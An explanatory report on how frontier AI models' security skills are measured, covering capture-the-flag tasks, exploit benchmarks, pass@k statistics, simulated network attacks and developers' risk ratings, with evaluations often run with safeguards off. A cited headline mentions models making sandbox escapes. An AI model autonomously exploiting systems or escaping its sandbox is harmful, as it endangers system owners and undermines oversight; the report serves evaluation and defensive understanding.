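# Measuring frontier AI progress on specialised professional tasks, with security research as the main case

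## What does it mean to measure a model's skill at professional work?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them. With most releases, the company says that the new model is better than the last one at some kind of skilled work, such as programming, legal drafting, laboratory planning or finding security flaws in software. Capability evaluation means testing these claims. Evaluators give models tasks from a profession, score the results, and compare scores across models and over time. They have tested models on security research more heavily than on the work of most other professions.

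### A string on a server

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a tester might store a random string of characters, called a flag, in a server file that outsiders should not be able to read, then ask a model to report the flag. Human teams also compete on such puzzles.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot act on the server by itself. The tester needs software, called a scaffold or sometimes a harness, that finds the commands in the model's output, runs them, and repeatedly feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold may also give the model a place to keep notes or a set of ready-made tools. A model that works in this loop until it finishes or runs out of budget is called an agent. The budget is usually a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (word pieces) the model may process in one attempt. These caps can be very large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for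 example, has let models use up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt at a simulated network attack.

If the agent doesn't return the string, the tester can reword the instructions, add a tool, raise the budget or allow more attempts. Evaluators use the term elicitation for everything they do to bring out a model's best performance without building a new model. A failure after little effort at elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, acknowledges that its results may underestimate the most that models can do.

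Safeguards also affect scores. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top, and a model that refuses to look for the string scores zero however skilled it is. The scaffold, prompts, budget and safeguard settings make up the setup, and every score applies to a model in a particular setup.

It can also be unclear which version of a model the tester used. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, at various points in a model's training, and two checkpoints can share a product name. This caused confusion over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which some people said was on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in security skills. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that this was roughly true of an internal checkpoint used in some early benchmark runs, but that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April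 2026 was much stronger.

Success on one task is weak evidence of skill, so testers collect dozens or hundreds of tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set with a fixed scoring rule. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated. Their scores are then so close to the achievable maximum that two models can score almost the same and still differ a good deal in skill. Epoch AI points out that this maximum can be lower than 100%, because some tasks have faulty problem statements that even a perfect solver could not satisfy.

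### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a new model is better at security research may mean any of three things. It may mean that the model itself is better, so that it recovers more target strings than the old model when both run in the same scaffold with the same budget. It may mean that the model and its setup together are better, so that the whole system, run as a competent user would run it, does more than last year's system, whatever the source of the gain. Or it may mean that professional practice is better, because security teams with access to the model find and repair more flaws, or do the same work in less time.

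Models, the products built around them, and professional practice can improve separately. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, AISI compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agents that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in a basic scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. So a company could ship a much better product around an unchanged model. That product might still not change practice, for instance if a security team already has more reported flaws than its staff can fix.

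Each claim needs its own kind of test. A benchmark measures the model if the tester uses the same setup for every model. If each company tests its own model in its own scaffold, the published scores compare systems, each consisting of a model and its scaffold.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. Over such a long task, the result depends heavily on notes, tools and budget, so it is best read as a result for the model with its setup. The same is true of a field test, which is a trial on real software, real systems or paid work. A field test is more realistic than a cyber range because nobody built the task to be solvable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that specialises in security tests of frontier models, includes tests of this kind. Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a checkable objective on current off-the-shelf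 software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no prepared route.

Only a trial with people gives direct evidence of how AI affects work in practice. Some participants do the work with AI help, comparable participants do it without, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. AISI has run such a comparison in biology, where people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols with either frontier models or the internet alone.

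### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To get the string, the agent must do two different jobs. The first is vulnerability discovery, which means finding a flaw on the server, such as a program that mishandles a certain kind of request. The second is exploit development, which means working out how to use that flaw to access the file. Epoch AI warns against conflating the two and notes that an attacker needs both.

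Defenders, by contrast, can repair a flaw without exploiting it, so discovery alone is very useful to them. Exploit development still helps, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and spares people from investigating whether it is a false alarm.

The information a model receives at the start affects which skills a test measures. Many security benchmarks give the model a description of a known flaw and require it only to write the exploit, so a high score is not evidence that the model could have found the flaw itself.

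### Why security gets measured so much

The string on the server is either right or wrong, and a program can check it instantly. Other security tasks have checks that are nearly as clear-cut. In one common design, the model must produce an input that crashes a piece of software, and the attempt counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version. No expert has to read the output, so testers can run thousands of attempts.

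A lawyer has to grade a legal memo, judging whether the argument holds, whether the cited cases apply, and whether the memo deals with the client's actual problem. That lawyer charges by the hour and may disagree with the next one. Biology falls somewhere between law and security research in how easily work can be checked. AISI uses language models to score laboratory protocols on a ten-point feasibility scale, and has had to carry out selected protocols in a real laboratory to validate the scores.

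Machine checking has limits even in security. A matching string proves that the agent obtained the string, but not how it did so. Epoch AI reports that one benchmark, which requires the model to exploit a particular flaw, relies on a second language model to judge whether the first model used that flaw.

Evaluators measure security skills partly because it is convenient, but also because the skills that let a defender find flaws also help an attacker. Governments and developers both want to know how advanced a model's skills are before the public can use it.

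### One attempt or many

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so its score depends on how attempts are counted. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Its single-attempt success rate, written pass@1, is 30%, which means it usually fails. Another statistic, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On this one task, the model's pass@10 is 100% because at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

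If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the relation between the two is simple. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 51% in two attempts, 83% in five, and 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, in ten. Anyone who can make ten attempts is therefore almost certain to succeed at least once, even though the model fails most of the time.

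Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of *p* for the formula. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and at the bottom of that range the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 50%, far short of 97%. A more common mistake is to apply the formula to an average over many tasks. If a model cracks three of ten servers every time and never cracks the other seven, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 30%. For a benchmark with an average single-attempt rate of 30%, the expected pass@10 can lie anywhere between 30% and 97%, depending on how much the difficulty varies between tasks. On a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

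The right metric depends on the consequences of failure and on who has to recognise a success. An attacker who can retry unnoticed and can tell immediately when an attempt has worked should use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is less useful to a law firm that gets ten memos, three of them good, because the firm still has to pay someone to find those three.

Published scores are based on different numbers of attempts per task. Most of the roughly fifteen security benchmarks that Epoch AI collected use pass@1, but one Anthropic benchmark uses pass@8, and OpenAI has reported pass@12 on its CTF tasks and pass@16 on its cyber ranges. Under pass@16, a range that the model completes once in sixteen attempts counts as solved, even though the model's success rate per attempt is about 6%.

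### What the developers claim

Anthropic made two statements in 2026 that are specific enough to test. In April, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in the ability to spot vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, describes a "striking leap in cyber capabilities relative to prior models", including the ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, largely because of these capabilities.

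OpenAI's claim is a rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The top level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-5.6 models one level lower, at "High", writing that they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI published its newest rating on 17 November 2026 in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's everyday model,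 GPT-6.2 Sol, both meet the Critical threshold, according to the passage reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

Anthropic's claim is a comparison, which an older model in the same setup could refute. OpenAI's claim is that its model meets a fixed bar. GPT-6 Astra had already cleared that bar in September 2026, so the November rating is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor. OpenAI's claim also covers the model's setup, since OpenAI explains the Critical level as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". Outside tests of the claim have had mixed results. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI considers its results to support the rating, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

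Neither statement is about professional practice, though the companies' marketing comes closer. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 under the heading "A new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Two weeks earlier, it had called a specialised model "a major leap in security research" in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. These phrases are too vague to test until someone decides what to count.

### Who tests from outside

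AISI is a British government organisation, founded in 2023, that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Developers give it access that the public does not have. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI ran the models with their security safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the results do not describe the public product. Irregular also works with the developers, and it assessed GPT-6 Astra under a joint arrangement with OpenAI.

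METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, such as 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. Lyptus Research has applied this measure to cybersecurity. RAND, an American non-profit that has long done defence and policy research, also studies the security risks of frontier models.

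Epoch AI relies mostly on other organisations' measurements. For its review of Mythos Preview, it combined published scores from many sources into a single index of security skill. Several of those scores came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, so even an outside assessment can depend partly on the developers' own numbers.

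## What do security benchmarks test, and which still separate the best models?

Most security benchmarks test models on recreated versions of old software with flaws that its makers have since repaired. The benchmarks differ in how much the model learns about the flaw in advance and in what it has to do with it. In some, it only needs to crash the program, while in others it has to take control of the program with the usual defences running, which is much harder. A model can be nearly perfect at crashing programs and still fail almost every time at taking them over.

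The table lists the main public benchmarks and AISI's private one. Epoch AI describes all of them in an appendix to its review of Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | Material | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 CTF tasks from four competitions | A puzzle | The correct flag |
| AISI's private suite | CTF tasks at four difficulty levels | A target system with weaknesses | The correct flag |
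| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects | A written description of the flaw | An input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications | An application with a known flaw, in some versions with no description of it | Any one of eight outcomes, such as access to protected files |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | The vulnerable software, a short description and the repair | Up to 16 steps towards full control |
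| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | The source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code by means of that flaw |
| SCONE-bench | 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain | The contract's code | Taking the money in a simulation |
| CTI-REALM | Reports on attackers' methods, and system logs | The reports | Rules that detect the attacks in the logs, scored from 0 to 1 |

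### Puzzles

Cybench uses tasks that were recent in 2024 and range widely in difficulty. AI World reports that the hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved about 17% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, solved roughly all of them given thirty attempts at each, and Mythos Preview then solved all of them on the first attempt. Cybench can no longer measure improvement, and Anthropic has stopped running it.

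AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four levels (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) and plots a model's average success rate at each. This is more useful than a single total because the expert tasks can still separate models after every model has mastered the easy ones. Expert tasks still separated models in June 2026. In a statement that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, AISI said that on expert tasks, early checkpoints of the new model did about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5.

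### From a crash to full control

CyberGym and ExploitGym come from overlapping groups of researchers, and both mostly use mistakes in how programs handle memory. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to produce the right crash. ExploitGym gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw, which it has to turn into a working exploit.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes 520 of its flaws from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each target holds a flag that a model can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. A second agent then judges whether the model used the intended flaw, because old software often has other, easier ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157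 of them through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 captured 36, with 15 through the intended flaw.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers fewer flaws but scores them in more detail. Lee and Brumley object that a pass/fail score gives the same result to a model that gets nowhere and one that nearly succeeds. They divide the route from flaw to full control into 16 steps, and a model earns a point for each step it demonstrates. Two points are for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, and four for controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage from flaws of this type. Another five are for getting past the sandbox, and the last two are for taking over the running program. A program, not a language model, checks every step. For the harder steps, it sets challenges with random values that change each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming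 success or reusing an old answer.

A model that triggers all 41 flaws but gets no further with any of them scores 5 out of 16 points, or 31%, without building an exploit. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 points by triggering most of the flaws and, for the most part, stopping there. Lee and Brumley found that the publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but that of these only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws under the same conditions.

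The two benchmarks also differ in the defences a model faces. ExploitBench keeps all of V8's normal protections on, while ExploitGym's headline results are for software with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched those protections on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. A success in ExploitGym's default setting is therefore weaker evidence that a model can attack well-defended software.

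ExploitGym and ExploitBench limit effort differently. ExploitGym's main results allow two hours per task, while ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley prefer turns because a time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow that day. They point out that under ExploitGym's time limit, some models took about eight times as many turns as others. Slow service can't explain all of that difference, because the model that took the fewest turns, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped after 14 minutes on average. It exploited 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 worked for 67 minutes on average and exploited 15. Because Opus 4.7 stopped so much sooner, its lower score doesn't show that it was less skilled.

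### Web applications, contracts and detection rules

CVE-Bench, named after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue of publicly known flaws, tests models on web applications, where an attacker is more likely to abuse a badly checked request than to corrupt memory. Lee and Brumley cite an early top score of 13%, but scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 applications and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so the model must find the flaw from outside before exploiting it.

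SCONE-bench also combines discovery and exploitation, but the model can read the code. Anthropic developed the benchmark with outside researchers and measures results in simulated dollars, so a few contracts that hold a lot of money can dominate the total. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran a new version with 12 contracts that were attacked in real life after the tested models' training data ended. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

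Epoch AI lists SCONE-bench as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100% on it, but that score comes from a run on 12 contracts. This is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 405, because even a model that fails on one contract in ten has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of passing all 12.

CTI-REALM, from Microsoft, is the only benchmark in Epoch AI's collection of about fifteen that explicitly concerns defence. The model reads threat intelligence (reports on how attackers operate) and writes rules to detect the same behaviour in logs from computers and cloud services. The score depends on how well the rules work. Security teams do this work every day. It has little in common with building an exploit, so a model that scores well on ExploitGym may not score well on CTI-REALM.

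### Why a test can be finished below 100%

Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. The maximum for ExploitGym is much lower because its builders did not limit it to flaws they knew to be exploitable, and many flaws can crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. The builders told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% of the flaws allowed full exploitation with standard defences off, and Epoch AI settled on 65% as the maximum.

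Mythos Preview's 157 successes show what this does to a score. The raw score is

157 / 898 = 17.5%.

With a ceiling of 65%, only about 0.65 × 898 = 584 of the flaws are exploitable, and the rescaled score is

157 / 584 = 26.9%.

If the ceiling were 60% or 70%, the ends of the builders' range, Mythos Preview's rescaled score would be 29.1% or 25.0%. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two models' scores. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws, and Mythos Preview exploited 1.31 times as many, whatever the ceiling. But the ceiling greatly affects how much room is left for improvement. A later model with a raw score of 60% would appear to have 40% of the test left to solve, but with a 65% ceiling it would have solved 92% of what is solvable.

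CyberGym's real ceiling is probably below 95%. Epoch AI suspects this because the instructions do not make it very clear that the model must use the described flaw and no other. Results that Anthropic published in June 2026 support the suspicion. Mythos 5 reproduced the intended flaw in 83.8% of tasks (88.2% after rescaling) but crashed the software in some way in 99.4%. In about 96% of the tasks it failed, it therefore crashed the software without reproducing the intended flaw.

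A better model might avoid some of these failures by reading the description more carefully, but others may be caused by the description itself. Either way, CyberGym is now a poor test of whether a model can work out how to crash a program, which is what it was designed to measure.

### Which tests were exhausted by spring 2026

By April 2026, Cybench was saturated and CyberGym nearly so. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Anthropic had to rely on searches for new flaws in real software, whose results are impressive but hard to turn into a score for comparing models.

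CyberGym lasted about a year as a useful benchmark. Its builders released it in 2025. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that they were planning a test of exploitation early in 2026 when they discovered that a group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had the same idea. The two groups worked together for about three months and published the ExploitGym paper in May. ExploitBench came out the same month.

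The best models initially scored well below the maximum on the new tests, as ExploitGym's first results show. Those results are all for models run with their safeguards off, a two-hour limit and standard defences disabled.

| Model | Flaws exploited (of 898) | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
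| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The best model exploited about forty times as many flaws as the worst. The ranking at the top depends on the target, since GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel. Each model ran in its own developer's scaffold where there was one, so the scores reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

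Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees are co-authors on the ExploitGym paper. According to the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies gave feedback, provided model access and helped run some experiments. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran all the Claude models and gave the transcripts to the ExploitBench team, which checked them.

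Multi-step tests such as CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to complete a whole operation, also still separated the leading models that spring. Epoch AI's combined index of all these scores did too, largely because it included the newer benchmarks.

### Scores since June

Anthropic's next two system cards allow a comparison of four of its models. Opus 4.8 was the most capable model it sold to the general public before June 2026. Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Two of the tests in the table below are Anthropic's own. In the Firefox test, developed with Mozilla, the browser's maker, the model receives known crashes in one version of Firefox's JavaScript engine and must pick a usable one and build an exploit from it. Some of the browser's defences are absent. OSS-Fuzz, named after a Google project that tests open-source software automatically, gives the model an entry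 point into a program but no hint about any flaw. The model must find a flaw and exploit it as fully as it can.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: intended flaw reproduced | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% | not run |
| ExploitBench: average points out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| Firefox: complete exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
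| OSS-Fuzz: any crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top grade | 0 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

The first two columns illustrate saturation. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos Preview by only five percentage points on CyberGym, but Mythos Preview succeeds eight times as often on the Firefox test. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 often got partial control of the program but rarely turned that into a complete exploit. A test that ends at the crash cannot distinguish partial control from a complete exploit.

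CyberGym was even less informative about Mythos 5, whose 0.7-point lead over Mythos Preview could be due to chance. With 1,507 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic then retired the benchmark.

Scores on the Firefox test also neared the maximum within months. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had built 245 exploits in 250 attempts, so a successor could build at most five more.

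ExploitBench was still useful in September. Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. If a complete exploit earns all 16 points, as Epoch AI describes the scoring, the other attempts averaged about 8 points, which is well beyond a crash, so the model usually got partway through building an exploit even when it did not finish. The table's figure of 12.61 is from a version of the test in which the scaffold prompts the model to continue if it stops early. Without that prompt, the model averaged 11.80.

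ExploitGym was also far from solved when it was released, and Anthropic reports a further gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The new counts aren't directly comparable with the 157 from May, because the version Anthropic used in September has 869 flaws instead of 898, and Anthropic ran it with a six-hour limit as well as a two-hour one. Anthropic also had each model judge whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which is not ideal.

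All the Mythos scores are for models with their safeguards off. Most customers get Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. On most of Anthropic's products, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so for this kind of work Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 in the left column.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and a version for general use on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic says the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities. That would be a change from the previous release, because discovery is the one skill in the table where Mythos 5.1 made no progress. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show where the model falls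 on any of these scales.

### The missing test of discovery

In June 2026, Epoch AI noted that no unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code. This gap is odd, since finding flaws is the skill defenders need most.

Existing public tests only partly measure whether a model can find flaws in source code without being told what to look for. CyberGym uses relevant software, but the model is told what to look for. OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench requires the model to discover flaws without access to source code. SCONE-bench requires a model to find flaws in code, but only in smart contracts, and Mythos Preview solved every task in the latest version. BountyBench, which Lee and Brumley describe, has a separate detection task, but it covers only 40 bug bounties for web applications.

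Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test might come closest to what is missing. The test is private and covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects. Its main measure of discovery is the share of targets on which the model causes any crash. Mythos 5 scored 80.0%, Opus 5 (which Anthropic released between Mythos 5 and 5.1) 79.4%, and Mythos 5.1 78.7%. If each model made one attempt per entry point, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points either way, so these scores do not separate the three models.

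Yet the same three models differ widely at exploitation. Opus 5 got the top grade on 4 targets and Mythos 5.1 on 17. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 completed an exploit in 52.4% of attempts, against 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. One explanation is that progress in discovery has slowed while exploit development has continued to improve. The other is that the discovery test has a ceiling near 80%, perhaps because the remaining crashes are impractical to find within the budget. To determine which is right, someone would have to examine the failed targets, as Epoch AI did with CyberGym's vague descriptions.

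Defining a discovery as a crash also excludes serious flaws that never cause one, such as a program letting the wrong person read a file.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a hobbyist's benchmark built from flaws that Mythos Preview had found in real software. The benchmark gives other models the code from before each flaw was fixed and tests whether they can detect and describe the flaw without hints. This is the right task, but it covered only nine flaws in May 2026. The benchmark is also biased in favour of Mythos Preview, because it includes only flaws that Mythos Preview is known to have found and leaves out any that it would miss but another model could find.

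A larger version will be hard to score. An exploit either works or doesn't, but a report of a flaw may be a false alarm. A fair score has to count false alarms, because a model that reports a flaw in every function will find all the real ones. Counting them is difficult in real software, where a report that matches no known flaw may be wrong or may be a new discovery, and an expert has to find out which. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies largely in raising fewer false alarms, so a score that ignored them could miss much of that advantage.

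The gap does not seem to have closed quickly. Three months after Epoch AI pointed it out, Anthropic still measured discovery with its in-house OSS-Fuzz test. The other three cyber tests in its September system card all started from known flaws.

### Why attack gets more attention than defence

Researchers have also built benchmarks that test defence. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier security benchmarks for AI agents, and only four involve exploitation. The other seven test skills such as reproducing a flaw, repairing it or writing secure code. One of these, SeCodePLT, has 1,658 tasks, the most on the list. The imbalance towards offence is mostly in the scores that developers publish and others compile.

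Developers' risk policies partly explain why security benchmarks test attack more than repair. Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. Models in the lower tier can give meaningful help with known methods of attack, while those in the upper tier can run whole operations by themselves and develop new offensive capabilities. The tier affects which safeguards the company needs before a release, so it has to know how good a model is at attacking, but it has no comparable need to know how good the model is at repairing software.

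Benchmark material is also plentiful, because projects that test software automatically have for years collected crashing inputs and the matching vulnerable versions. ExploitGym draws on several of these archives. Wang and colleagues add that defenders can use exploitation to judge how serious a flaw is, decide what to repair first and check that a protection works. These uses are real, but they cover only part of a defender's job, which also includes noticing intrusions, repairing software without breaking it and getting people to install the update.

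Some defensive tests still leave plenty of room for improvement. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, gives coding agents programming tasks and measures both whether the code works and whether it is secure. Its *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the agent running Anthropic's November model scored 64.8% for working code and 36.9% for security, after the company removed 63 solutions that the model had memorised from its training data. The security score matched Fable 5.1's. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is insecure, and Fable is the version with the stricter safeguards. Even so, the security score leaves far more room for improvement than scores on most of the offensive tests that developers were using at the start of the year.

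## Can models complete a whole attack on a simulated network?

Benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitBench end once the model has crashed or taken over one program. An intruder in a company network has to continue from there, moving from machine to machine towards whatever is worth stealing, and each step depends on what earlier steps revealed. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do all of this without human help. The model has to plan a route, keep track of what it has found over many hours, and notice when a plan isn't working.

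### Why long chains are hard

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of finishing is 0.9^32, or about 3%. If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.99^32, or about 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent, but the example shows why recovering from errors matters much more in a range than in a short puzzle.

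Early in 2026, models had many of the skills needed for a whole attack but could not combine them. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, scored 86% on individual network security tasks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws. But it failed every scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete operations, although it could use its tools up to 1,000 times per run. It often started well, for instance by identifying a plausible way in, but it could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages and did not adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong.

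Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds these scenarios from real incidents. Irregular works out which decisions the attackers faced and turns them into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds new simulated organisations that contain those routes, along with monitoring tools that react to an intruder and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training. Because each tree has several branches, testers can distinguish a model that failed at a step from one that chose a dead end. Irregular acknowledges that its measurement of how errors build up over long runs is still coarse.

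Later OpenAI models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, succeeded in 27% of attempts on average, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra raised this to the 59% mentioned earlier. Simulated network attacks that test one skill at a time showed little of this improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on them and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first exploration to full takeover. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a weak route for it to find. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack, up from AISI's earlier estimate of 14 hours. This increase of more than 40% suggests that human hours are only a rough guide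 to how hard a range is.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed this range in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview succeeded more often on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, at 73%.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is higher than Opus 4.6's 16 mostly because of its three complete attempts. Its ten attempts made 220 steps, and the complete ones account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, so when Mythos Preview failed, it seems to have got only a little further than the older Opus 4.6. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's three best attempts and none of Opus 4.6's.

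AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment. The first checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

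The scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence for AISI's conclusion that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, though that conclusion may well be true.

### What ten attempts can establish

The difference between six successes and three could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes would be distributed at random among the twenty attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed, and in 62,120 of them one checkpoint gets at least three more successes than the other. So chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test and write the result as p = 0.37. By convention, researchers treat a difference as established only if p is below 0.05.

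Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion because they overlap widely. By Wilson's method, a common formula, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with about 31% to 83%. The interval given earlier for three in ten is slightly wider because it comes from a more cautious method.

Even the April result is not statistically significant. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of ten, which gives p = 0.21 on Fisher's test. A single complete attack does prove that a model can carry out the attack in that setup, which is why the April result was important. Measuring how often it succeeds takes many more runs. If two checkpoints had true success rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many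 attempts would be expensive, since each can use up to 100 million tokens.

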